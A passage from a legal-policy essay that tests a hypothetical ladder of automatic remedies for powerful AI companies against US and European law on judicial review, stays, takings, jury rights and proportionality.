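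However, whoever designs the index can choose the targets indirectly. Suppose that two companies have the following ratings.

| | Computing | Market share | Public dependence | Score with weights of 60/20/20 | Score with weights of 20/20/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 95 | 60 | 50 | 79 | 61 |
| Company B | 60 | 70 | 95 | 69 | 83 |

With the first set of weights, A must halt its acquisitions and B only pays the levy. With the second, A only pays the levy, and B must halt its acquisitions and open its systems to rivals. Either set is easy to justify, since computing is scarce and public dependence is dangerous. An official who knows the ratings in advance can decide which company to target and then write the justification.

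This kind of retaliation might also be harder to prove. The bans on Anthropic came with angry public announcements, which helped the company show why officials had acted. A new set of weights would come with a technical memo and apply to everyone. The design rules above add to the problem, because *Bowsher* prevents Congress from giving the binding measurement to its own officer, and Kavanaugh's approach would put independent commissions under the President's control as well. The person best able to use the index to retaliate may therefore be someone the President can dismiss.

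The tariff case shows how quickly an official can change a number when nothing restrains him. Within days of announcing a 34 per cent "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods, the President raised it to 84 per cent, and the next day to 125 per cent.

A statute could require the agency to publish new weights two years before they take effect, which would make it much harder to aim them at particular companies. By then the companies' ratings would have changed, and the administration might have changed too. But the index would leave out any new source of power for two years, a long time in AI. Congress could allow faster changes within a narrow band, as in *Hampton*, and require the full two years for anything larger.

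Fixing the weights in the statute gives companies the most protection from a hostile administration but makes the index slower to update. It doesn't protect them from a hostile Congress, which could choose weights that make only one company fail the index, although the ban on bills of attainder partly limits this.

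## Whether the courts can be kept out

A company can enforce its right to a hearing, or to an accurate score, only if some court will listen to it. Lawsuits are slow, though, and speed is the main attraction of an automatic trigger, so a legislature may want to keep judges away from it. It could restrict them in four ways:

- delay, so that the company can sue only after the regulator has finished or the remedy has taken effect;
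- channelling, so that it can sue only in one named court, usually within a short deadline;
- narrowing, so that the court may examine only certain questions, or must defer to the regulator's answers;
- abolition, so that no court may examine the measure at all.

US law gives legislatures considerable room to delay judicial review or channel it through particular courts or procedures, and some room to narrow it, but judges try hard not to read a statute as abolishing it. European human-rights law allows less narrowing.

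### One court and a short deadline

One of the strictest limits on judicial review that the Supreme Court has upheld dates from the Second World War. Under the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942, an official set maximum prices, and charging more was a crime. A trader who thought a price unlawful had 60 days to protest to the official and could then appeal to a special Emergency Court of Appeals. No other court could consider the objection, not even the one trying the trader for charging too much.

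A federal court convicted Albert Yakus of selling beef above the maximum price, which he had not protested. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). The majority thought 60 days was long enough to protest, because the official could allow more time for evidence, and noted that the Act did not force anyone to keep selling at a loss. One defendant went to jail (Greve 2019). Justice Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress may limit the courts' part in an administrative process, but that any court that does take part must be able to judge whether the law is constitutional (EBSCO, *Yakus v. United States*).

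A legislature could cite *Yakus* to defend a rule that a company must dispute its score within 60 days or not at all. But Yakus himself had a real opportunity to object and did not use it, and Justice Powell suggested in 1978 that the decision might depend on Congress's wartime powers. The Court has also become less willing to infer that a statute bars later challenges. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), it held that a statute sending challenges to an agency's orders to particular courts does not by itself require other courts to accept the agency's reading of the law in later enforcement suits.

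Milder limits on which court can hear a challenge are common in peacetime. Anthropic, for example, had to take one of its 2026 claims directly to the D.C. Circuit. The law in OpenJurist's *12 USC 4623* more closely resembles a ladder of remedies. It gives the housing-finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ten days to challenge the capital class their regulator assigns them, and they can do so only in the D.C. Circuit. A company in the lowest class cannot use this procedure.

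Congress can also make a company wait before going to court. In *Shalala v Illinois Council* (2000), an association of nursing homes went straight to court to challenge the rules for punishing substandard homes. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the homes first had to go through the agency, using the Medicare statute's own procedure, and could reach a judge only at the end. An AI company might similarly have to wait for a final score before it could challenge the formula in court.

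Making a company wait for judicial review is harder to defend if the company must break the law to get it. This is a particular danger with self-executing duties, since there may be no official decision to challenge. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), Minnesota had backed its railway rates with fines and prison terms so heavy that no railway would dare test the rates by charging more. The Supreme Court held that these penalties were unconstitutional, regardless of the merits of the rates. A company that thinks its score is 69 therefore needs some way to ask a court before it buys a rival, or at least an assurance that the penalty will be modest if it is wrong.

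### Abolishing review

In *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court started from a "strong presumption that Congress intends judicial review". Some family doctors had sued over a Medicare regulation that set different payments to doctors for similar services. The government argued that Congress had barred the courts from reviewing how much Medicare paid. The Court read that bar as covering disputes about individual amounts but not a challenge to the rule for calculating them.

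A statute providing that "no court shall review a company's score" would probably have the same gap. The company could still argue in court, though not at its hearing before the regulator, that the agency's formula went beyond what Congress had authorised.

Clearer statutory wording can keep more disputes out of court, but it has never clearly kept out constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed Doe after he disclosed that he was gay. The statute let the agency's director dismiss any employee whenever he thought it advisable in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that judges could not second-guess whether the dismissal was advisable, but that Doe could still argue that it was unconstitutional. This reading of the statute let the Court avoid deciding whether Congress could bar such a claim from every court.

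An abolition clause would therefore be weakest where the legislature most wanted it. A company that had to sell half its business without a hearing would have a strong constitutional claim, whereas one that had to publish some figures might have only a statutory complaint, which Congress can more easily keep out of court. British judges have been just as resistant to such clauses. In *Anisminic* (1969), a statute barred court challenges to a commission's determinations, but the House of Lords held that this did not protect a determination based on a legal error.

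### A court with 24 hours to decide

Congress went unusually far in narrowing review when it wrote the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets the government liquidate a large financial company whose collapse would endanger the economy. GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* sets out the procedure:

1. The Treasury Secretary determines that the company qualifies and tells it so.
2. If the company's board does not consent, the Secretary files a secret petition with the federal district court in Washington. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition can go to prison for up to five years.
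3. After a hearing, the court decides whether two of the Secretary's findings were "arbitrary and capricious": that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it is a financial company.
4. If the court has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically and the liquidation begins.

If the judge rejects the petition, the Secretary may amend it and refile it immediately. If the petition succeeds, the company has 30 days to appeal on the same two questions, and no court may suspend the liquidation in the meantime. Officials must also consider whether a private rescue is likely and why ordinary bankruptcy would be inadequate, but the court cannot review their conclusions.

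It is unclear whether all of this is constitutional. Several states challenged it, but in 2015 the D.C. Circuit declined to decide because no liquidation had yet harmed them. Even so, the company gets notice, the government's findings and a hearing before a judge before the liquidation starts, none of which the invented statute offers.

The reason for the deadline also applies poorly to AI. Creditors who learn that a financial company is about to fail will pull out their money within hours, and a day may be enough to establish that it cannot pay its debts. A judge could hardly check a composite score in that time, especially if it included confidential data about rivals and a survey of experts. Under a rule that treats silence as approval, the regulator would win the cases that were too hard to decide by the deadline.

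### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment gives companies further protection against federal fines. It preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that English common-law courts used to hear, as opposed to those in courts of equity, which sat without juries and mostly granted orders such as injunctions. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud, mainly because such penalties are meant to punish. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) notes Justice Sotomayor's warning in her *Jarkesy* dissent that more than 200 statutes might be in doubt.

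On 4 June 2026 the Court explained how an agency can still issue fines. The FCC had found that mobile carriers failed to protect customers' location data, and it fined them nearly $200 million in total, including $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. Those two paid under protest and argued that they should have had a jury, but the Court ruled against them by eight votes to one.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that no jury was necessary because the FCC's orders did not oblige anyone to pay. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the orders as "not self-executing". If a company ignores one, the Justice Department has five years to sue. If it sues, a jury considers the case afresh, giving no weight to the FCC's findings. Until the government wins, no interest accrues on the fine, and the FCC may not hold it against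 the company in other proceedings.

Justice Thomas agreed with this analysis but wanted to give the carriers their money back, because the FCC had told them in its orders to pay within 30 days. The majority left open whether the carriers could get a refund, according to Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026).

A federal AI law therefore probably cannot impose a binding fine just because a company has crossed a level or broken a halt that followed. The regulator could calculate and announce the fine, but could not collect it until a jury had decided the disputed facts. To stay safely within the FCC ruling, Congress would also have to stop the regulator from charging interest in the meantime or counting the unpaid fine towards the company's next score. This design brings back some of the discretion that an automatic trigger is meant to remove, because the Justice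 Department decides whether to sue. Congress could reduce that problem by letting the regulator bring its own lawsuits, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions.

The levy at 60 is easier to defend, because the Court has long treated the collection of revenue as an exception to the jury right. It would help if the levy applied at the same rate to every company above the level and looked nothing like a punishment. A company could insist on a jury for a $1 million fine but normally not for the divestiture of its largest division, because orders to sell a business come from the powers of the courts of equity, which generally sat without juries.

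### Capital Bank and the binding finding

Article 47 of the EU Charter guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court to anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires an effective remedy from a national authority, which need not be a court. Article 6 of the Convention is stricter and entitles people and companies to a fair hearing by an independent tribunal on their civil rights and obligations. The tribunal must be able to examine every question of fact and law relevant to the dispute.

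In *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights applied this to a nearly automatic trigger. In 1997, during a financial crisis, Bulgaria passed a law requiring its central bank to revoke the licence of any bank that left a debt unpaid for more than seven working days, or whose liabilities exceeded its assets. The central bank did not have to warn the bank or consider its objections. The revocation took effect immediately, and no court could review it. The central bank then had to ask a court to wind the bank up.

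On 20 November 1997 the central bank sent Capital Bank a fax revoking its licence. It had concluded that the bank's liabilities exceeded its assets by about 1.07 billion old leva and that the bank had failed to pay a debt of about $438,000. Capital Bank maintained that it had already paid the debt and had money in American accounts. Two experts later examined the bank's solvency for prosecutors and came to opposite conclusions, even though the tests looked simple.

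The Sofia City Court refused to review the central bank's finding. The judges said they needed only the revocation order and a copy of it, and they dismissed the commercial bank's evidence as "absolutely irrelevant". On final appeal, Bulgaria's highest civil court agreed that the finding was binding.

The bank also had no independent representation. Administrators chosen by the central bank had replaced its directors, and the liquidators who followed came from a list that the central bank controlled. The liquidators did not appeal, and the case continued only because the public prosecutor did, arguing that the lower court had approved the petition without properly examining it.

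The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Capital Bank. The bank's right to a fair hearing had been violated in two ways, because no court had independently examined whether it was insolvent and its representatives depended on its opponent. The lack of any safeguard against arbitrary action also violated its property rights. The judges accepted that the central bank's expertise deserved considerable weight and that a crisis can justify acting without notice. But a court could have checked the bank's solvency with the help of experts, under a strict time limit if necessary. The matter was not very urgent, because the central bank had already restricted Capital Bank's business and had it supervised for more than six months. The central bank could also have suspended the licence provisionally while it heard Capital Bank's objections.

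The judgment came too late to save the bank. Its liquidators had sold the whole business, and it had ceased to exist in April 2005, seven months earlier. The judges awarded no damages because they could not tell how a proper hearing would have ended. Bulgaria had to pay 4,000 euros towards legal costs, which would do little to deter a government that wants to bypass the courts.

### A right to review that nobody could use

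Bulgaria began to allow judicial review of these decisions in 2007, but in *Korporativna Targovska Banka AD v. Bulgaria* (2022) the European Court of Human Rights found that this had not solved the problem. After a run on the bank in June 2014, the central bank replaced the bank's directors with administrators. In November it concluded that the bank's own funds were about minus 1.9 billion euros, which obliged it to revoke the licence.

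Only the administrators could now sue on the bank's behalf, and they answered to the central bank, which had relied on their reports. Bulgaria's administrative court refused to hear the majority shareholder, the former directors, the depositors and the bondholders. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that nobody had both the right and a reason to seek review, and it found much the same violations as in *Capital Bank*.

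A statute that puts a trustee in charge of a company that has to sell a division could easily leave the old board unable to appeal. Dodd-Frank avoids this mistake by letting the old board appeal even after a receiver has taken over the company.

The bank needed a real opportunity to contest the findings, with access to the reports behind them. The judges also considered what it should get if it eventually won. The revocation had affected customers, creditors and the financial system for more than seven years, so the bank might have to be compensated instead of getting its licence back. The same would probably apply to a mistaken divestiture.

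### How much the court must be able to check

Neither Bulgarian judgment rejected fixed tests as such. If the law makes only the score relevant, a court that can check only the score may still examine everything that matters to the dispute. But the court must be able to check whether the score of 91 was correct. If it can check only that the regulator published that score, it is in the same position as the Sofia City Court.

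A fairly deferential check is probably enough for a disclosure duty, since the company loses little if a reasonable-looking score later proves wrong. A levy needs closer review of both the score and the revenue, but the court can do that after payment and order a refund. For a halt, the court should be able to recalculate the score within weeks.

For an access duty or a divestiture, a court would need to review more than the score, because the score does not determine the price of access or which division to sell. Suppose a company's score is correctly calculated at 93 and the regulator orders it to sell its data centres, although selling its much smaller cloud-software business would also bring the score below 90. A judge who could ask only whether the company had reached 90 would have to approve the order, even though the company's complaint was about the choice of division.

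### What a stay does to an automatic remedy

A stay is a court order that suspends a measure while a lawsuit continues. If a company could get one just by suing, almost every company would sue. For example, a twelve-month halt might cost a company $1.2 billion, and its lawsuit might last 18 months. If the company can earn 5 per cent a year on its money, postponing that cost is worth about $85 million, which would pay for the lawsuit even if the company were certain to lose. The company could also use the delay to complete the acquisition that the halt was meant to prevent. But if the court can never grant a stay, the halt will end six months before the judgment, and a company that wins will already have gone through all of it.

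Congress has sometimes, but not always, barred courts from pausing a measure while it is being challenged. It barred the wartime Emergency Court of Appeals from suspending a price rule before final judgment, and *Yakus* upheld this because the alternative might have been runaway inflation. Dodd-Frank also forbids stays. Under PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §4583*, which applies to some orders against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, filing a challenge does not pause the order, but the court may pause it.

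EU law takes the same middle course, and a company seeking a suspension must usually show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. ByteDance failed to show this in February 2024, so it had to comply with its gatekeeper duties while its case continued. In Germany, by contrast, a challenge to an official order normally suspends it, but public charges remain payable. The German rules would suit the upper part of the ladder rather well, since the levy would be due at once while the sale would be on hold.

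When deciding whether to grant a stay, US courts generally ask whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and how a stay would affect others and the public. An automatic trigger makes the first question easier to answer than in an ordinary antitrust case. A company at 97 that cannot point to any error would have little chance of a stay, while one at 91 might need to prove only a small counting error.

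## When the state must pay for what it takes or orders sold

A company that fails to get a stay may still be able to claim money. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The clause does not require a hearing or payment before the taking, so it more often makes the government pay for a remedy than forbids the remedy.

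The main test came after Penn Central and several other railways in the American Northeast went bankrupt. Congress ordered them to transfer their useful lines to a new company, Conrail, in exchange for its shares and other securities. Creditors objected that the securities might be worth much less than the lines. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court let the plan go ahead because the owners could sue the government for any shortfall under the Tucker Act. Penn Central's estate eventually settled for about $2.1 billion. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court held that owners can go to federal court as soon as a local government takes property without paying, but added that judges should not normally block a taking if the owner can get compensation afterwards.

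The government has a reason to keep the courts open. If the hypothetical statute barred every lawsuit, including claims for compensation, nobody could argue that later payment would remedy the harm, and a judge would have a much stronger reason to stop the sale.

### What compensation leaves out

Critics can object that money can't put a company back together after a mistaken sale. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that the clause accepts irreversible losses by design, since the government may demolish a family's home to build a road if it pays for the house. Shareholders mostly own a company for the money, so payment comes closer to making them whole than it does for the family. Due process still requires a hearing before the sale, which protects a company whose score is wrong.

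I think the reply mostly works, but compensation can leave even shareholders short.

Courts award market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took land in Maryland that was unusually good for growing a particular kind of corn. The owners could not restart their canning business elsewhere, but the government had to pay only for the land. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), by contrast, the Army took over a working laundry in Omaha for several years, and the Court required the government to pay for the customers the owner lost in the meantime.

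A working AI division is more like the laundry, so the price should include the value of its customers and reputation. The price probably would not include value that the division had only as part of its old company, for example because its engineers had built its data centres around that company's models.

### Two tests for a taking

Courts apply a strict test when the government physically takes over property and a much more lenient one when it regulates what the owner may do with it.

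Under the strict test, even a tiny intrusion counts as a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), New York had made landlords accept cable-television equipment on their buildings. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, although the equipment was only a thin cable and some small boxes, and the state's usual payment for it was one dollar. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the same rule to movable goods, in a case about raisin growers who had to hand over 47 per cent of their crop one year. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended it to temporary access, in a case about a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year.

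Most other measures fall under the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the railway build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above Grand Central Terminal. The Court found no taking after considering three factors: the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose under this test, and the Court has upheld land-use rules that cut a property's value by 75 per cent and even more than 90 per cent.

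A regulation that leaves land with no economic use is also a taking, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). Whether this applies to other property is doubtful, because the *Lucas* Court warned that new rules might make personal property worthless.

### Disclosure and trade secrets

A duty to publish can destroy a trade secret without taking anything physical from the company, because the secret is valuable only while rivals don't know it. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property under the Takings Clause in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and objected when the agency wanted to use and disclose the data.

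The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, companies could mark data as secret and the statute barred the agency from publishing them, so breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy for data submitted before 1972, when the statute did not address disclosure, or after 1978, when it expressly allowed disclosure. A legislature can therefore create a takings problem by promising confidentiality and later withdrawing the promise.

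According to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, only one court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority thought publication would destroy the property completely, while the other relied on *Penn Central*. Massachusetts had provided no way to claim compensation. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes about the value of data to arbitration, and Musser recommends a similar procedure for AI laws, since a court that can award payment has less reason to strike down the statute.

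A more recent decision favours regulators. Oregon requires drug companies to report how they price certain medicines, and officials may publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a takings challenge to that power as a whole. Applying the *Penn Central* factors, the court reasoned that drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry, that Oregon had long allowed such disclosures, and that a company could avoid them by not selling there. Publishing part of a secret might also leave much of its value intact. However, Oregon had never used the power, and a company could still bring a claim over a particular disclosure. In June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

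The same appeals court is now considering a similar claim from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and also objecting on free-speech grounds. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. He refused to suspend the law on 4 March because xAI had argued that differences between datasets matter to competition but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

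The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Atkins (2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*), the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

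As Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it. This helps xAI, because a developer that built a dataset in 2022 did not know these terms, unlike Monsanto after 1978. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly general summaries, and if California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable.

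The disclosure rung at 40 should therefore survive if it requires totals, ownership and safety results. It becomes riskier if it requires a company to publish the exact mixture of data used to train its best model, especially if the model was trained before the law passed. California's SB 53 avoids most of the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets. Giving a secret only to a regulator that must protect it also does much less damage than publishing it.

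### Levies

Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, because it creates a debt that the company can pay from any source and does not seize a particular asset. If every tax required compensation, the government would have to return whatever it collected. Even a ruinous rate doesn't normally turn a tax into a taking. In *A. Magnano Co. v. Hamilton* (1934), the Supreme Court upheld a Washington State tax of 15 cents a pound on butter substitutes, although a seller complained that it could no longer do business there.

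*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) shows that a levy can be unconstitutional if it reaches far into the past. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965. A 1992 law then made it help pay for the health care of more than 1,000 retired miners and dependants because the miners had worked for it decades earlier. The total cost might have reached $100 million. Four justices called this a taking. Justice Kennedy disagreed because the law demanded money rather than any identified property, but he thought that such extreme retroactivity violated due process. His vote gave Eastern a majority, but the four dissenters agreed with him about takings, so five justices rejected that theory.

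A levy on what a company earns after its power score reaches 60 raises little of this concern, but a levy on everything it had earned since 2015, before anyone had proposed such a score, would raise much more. Courts normally award money for a taking and leave the measure in place. In *Eastern*, however, the four justices who found a taking were willing to block the charge itself, because it would be pointless to make a company pay a sum and then sue to get it back.

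The government can usually collect a levy before the dispute about it is over, as *McKesson* showed for state taxes. The classic case is *Phillips v. Commissioner* (1931), in which tax officials pursued a former shareholder's estate for taxes that his dissolved company owed. Justice Brandeis held that when only property rights are at stake, the government may postpone the court hearing, as long as the eventual hearing is adequate. The estate could pay and sue for a refund, or appeal to a tax board.

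### Access for rivals

Whether an access duty counts as a physical invasion depends on what it lets rivals do. If they can install their own machines in the company's data centre, the duty closely resembles the one in *Loretto*. In *Bell Atlantic v. FCC* (1994), the D.C. Circuit struck down an order that made telephone companies give competitors space in their exchanges, because the order would probably have required the government to pay compensation and Congress had not clearly authorised it. Congress expressly authorised such orders two years later.

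An order to rent out computing time is a harder case. Nobody enters the building, but a chip cannot run a rival's work and the owner's at the same time. The company can argue that the order takes away its right to exclude others, as the organisers' access to the Californian farms did. The government can reply that it is only regulating a service. That reply is strongest against a cloud company that already rents servers to the public, because *Cedar Point* distinguished businesses that are generally open to visitors. A lab that keeps its whole cluster for its own research has a better claim.

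An order to let rivals query a model over the internet looks more like ordinary regulation. In *CDK Global v. Brnovich* (2021), the Ninth Circuit found that an Arizona law was unlikely to be a taking when it made suppliers of car dealers' software open it to outside companies chosen by the dealers. An order to hand over the model's weights is different because the company loses a trade secret once a rival has a copy. The *Monsanto* questions about the company's expectations then apply.

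Even if an access duty is a taking, it may not cost the government much, because the rivals can pay. After Congress gave cable companies a right to attach wires to electricity companies' poles, a federal appeals court held in *Gulf Power v. United States* (1999) that this was a taking but that the law provided a way to set fair compensation. The same court held in *Alabama Power v. FCC* (2002) that the cable companies normally had to pay only the extra cost of each attachment. A pole's owner could demand more only if the pole was full and the owner had another buyer waiting or a more valuable use for the space.

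AI chips are often in the same position as the full pole. Suppose an hour on a chip costs the owner $1 in electricity and wear, and customers would pay $3. If the chip is idle, a $1 payment leaves the owner no worse off. If the cluster is full and customers are waiting, the owner loses $2 on every hour it must sell for $1. At that rate, a duty to supply a million chip-hours a day would cost it $730 million a year. A single statutory price could therefore be fair one month and too low the next, so somebody has to be able to adjust it.

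### A $40 billion business sold in 180 days

Suppose a company reaches 90 and must sell its data-centre business within 180 days. The business would fetch $40 billion in an unhurried sale but sells for $30 billion. The company keeps the $30 billion, so the dispute is about who should bear the $10 billion loss.

A simple auction model shows how a deadline can produce such a gap. Assume each serious bidder values the business at between $20 billion and $50 billion, with every figure equally likely, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. With *n* bidders, the average price in billions of dollars is 20 + 30(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). Bidders need time to arrange financing, inspect the business and get approval from competition authorities. Assume two can do so within 180 days, three within a year and five within 18 months.

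| Deadline | Bidders | Average price | Seller's shortfall | Winner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | $30 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| One year | 3 | $35 billion | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 18 months | 5 | $40 billion | None | $5 billion |

In this model, the deadline mostly moves money from the seller's shareholders to the buyer, who on average pays $30 billion for something it values at $40 billion. If the sale is still profitable at the lower price, the Treasury bears $2.1 billion of the $10 billion loss, because it collects the 21 per cent federal corporate tax on a smaller gain. The shareholders bear the other $7.9 billion.

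The invented statute worsens the shortage of bidders by barring companies at 70 or above from acquiring others. Those companies are likely to include the ones with the most money and the best use for data centres.

To recover the $10 billion from the government, the company could compare itself to the raisin growers, since the law forces it to give up ownership of specific property. The government would answer that it received nothing and that the company chose the buyer and was paid. Under *Penn Central*, a $10 billion loss is 25 per cent of the value of the business and only 2.5 per cent of a company worth $400 billion, well below the losses that courts have allowed without compensation. TikTok and the owners of failed banks have made takings claims against drastic measures, mostly without success.

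*North American Co. v. SEC* (1946) also favours the government. Congress had ordered electricity holding companies to break up, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this took their property without compensation. But the Court stressed that the companies did not have to dump their holdings on the market for cash, because they could distribute shares to their own stockholders. A rigid 180-day sale lacks that protection. Antitrust divestitures also give the government only partial support, because courts order them after finding that a company broke the law, and a score of 90 does not prove a violation.

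The shareholders would therefore probably bear the loss, though a company would have a serious argument if the deadline made a low price almost certain. If a court found a taking, the natural award would be the $40 billion market value minus the $30 billion already received, plus interest. The government might still argue that the price from an honest auction was the real market value.

Congress could put the loss on taxpayers by having the government buy the business for $40 billion and resell it. Hawaii did something similar with land. There, 72 landowners held 47 per cent of the state's land, and a law let the state force sales to tenants at a fair price. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that breaking up concentrated ownership was a public use, even though the land went to private buyers. The case helps support the purpose behind the AI ladder,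 but the landowners in it were compensated.

In the model, allowing 18 months for the sale eliminates the shortfall but leaves the business with its owner for another year. The regulator could reduce the danger of that delay by ordering the company to run the business separately until the sale. The Supreme Court allowed much more time in 1961, when it ordered the chemical company du Pont to sell its 23 per cent stake in General Motors and gave it up to ten years.

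A trustee helps if the deadline is short because the company might stall. An independent trustee with 18 months and a duty to get a good price could wait for all five bidders, but one with the same 180 days would still face only two. In European merger cases, the seller usually has about six months to find a buyer, after which a trustee may sell with no minimum price. That rule gives the seller a strong reason to cooperate, but in a forced sale it also gives bidders a reason to wait. It would also strengthen the takings claim, because the company would no longer control the choice of buyer, the price or the timing.

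A spin-off avoids the auction. The company would distribute shares in the data-centre business to its existing shareholders, who could sell them when they liked. However, a founder who controls the company through a large shareholding might also control the new one, so the regulator would also have to limit the founder's votes.

### Less than full value in Europe

Under European human-rights law, the state must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. The property article of the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights normally expects the state to pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, though not always the full value.

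*Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986) concerned Britain's 1977 nationalisation of its aircraft and shipbuilding industries. The government paid the owners by a formula based on what their shares would have been worth in late 1973 and early 1974. The owners complained that this ignored inflation and the companies' later growth. The judges upheld the formula, giving the government wide latitude because it was carrying out a major economic reform. In *James v. United Kingdom*, decided the same year, they also upheld a law that let tenants on long leases buy their homes from the Duke of Westminster's estate for less than market value.

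The state has less latitude when it singles out one owner. In *Scordino v. Italy* (2006), Italy had taken a family's land for housing and paid about half its market value. The European Court of Human Rights held that this was too little for an isolated expropriation, which normally requires full value. The only company above 90 would call the AI ladder an isolated expropriation, and the government would call it an economic reform. If the government won, $30 billion for a $40 billion business might well be enough.

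German law is stricter because Article 14 of the constitution requires any statute that authorises expropriation to specify the nature and extent of compensation itself. The US Supreme Court could uphold the railway law because the owners could seek compensation under the Tucker Act, but a German court that classed the sale as an expropriation would have to strike down a statute with no compensation provision.

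## Whether a fixed consequence is proportionate

In Europe, whether the state should have forced the sale of a business depends largely on proportionality, even if the owner received full value. It may be hard for a ladder of remedies to pass that test because the legislature fixes each remedy in advance.

### Four steps in Europe, one in the United States

Lord Reed, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, set out the test in a 2013 judgment that UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) uses as its primer. A court asks four questions:

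1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim? (This is suitability.)
3. Would a less intrusive measure have served the aim without an unacceptable loss? (This is necessity.)
4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh what the measure contributes to the aim? (This is fair balance.)

A forced sale at a score of 90 would easily pass the first step, because preventing a company from gaining unaccountable power is a legitimate aim. The second step depends on whether the score tracks that power, the third on whether an access duty would have been enough, and the fourth on what the sale would destroy.

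American courts ask much less of economic laws. Under rational-basis review, a law is valid if the legislature could have had some legitimate reason for it, and the government does not have to prove that the law works. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on throwaway plastic milk bottles, although a state trial court had concluded from the evidence that the ban would not help the environment.

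In *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts rule that retired uniformed state police officers at 50. Robert Murgia had passed a medical examination four months before his retirement, and nobody disputed that he could do the job. The Court reasoned that fitness tends to decline with age and that the state did not have to assess each officer individually. A company at 91 that could prove it was harmless would be in much the same position as Murgia.

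The United States applies a proportionality test to punishments. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court defined in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) as fines grossly disproportional to the offence. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to fly out of the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, but the statute required him to forfeit all of it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was excessive because his only crime was failing to file a report and the sentencing guidelines capped his fine at $5,000.

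So a mandatory amount written into a statute does not bind an American court if the amount is wildly out of scale. But the clause covers only payments that are at least partly punishment, and reaching a score of 90 is not an offence, so the clause would do little against the levy or the sale. It is more useful to a company that faces an enormous automatic fine for breaking a halt, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether the clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court held in 2019 that it does.

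### Thresholds that measured the wrong thing

The closest European precedent for a forced sale triggered by numerical thresholds is *Vivendi v AGCOM* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020). To protect the variety of news and opinion, Italy barred any company with more than 40 per cent of all revenue in electronic communications from earning more than 10 per cent of the revenue in a wider "integrated communications system". That system included the press, broadcasting, cinema, outdoor advertising and sponsorship.

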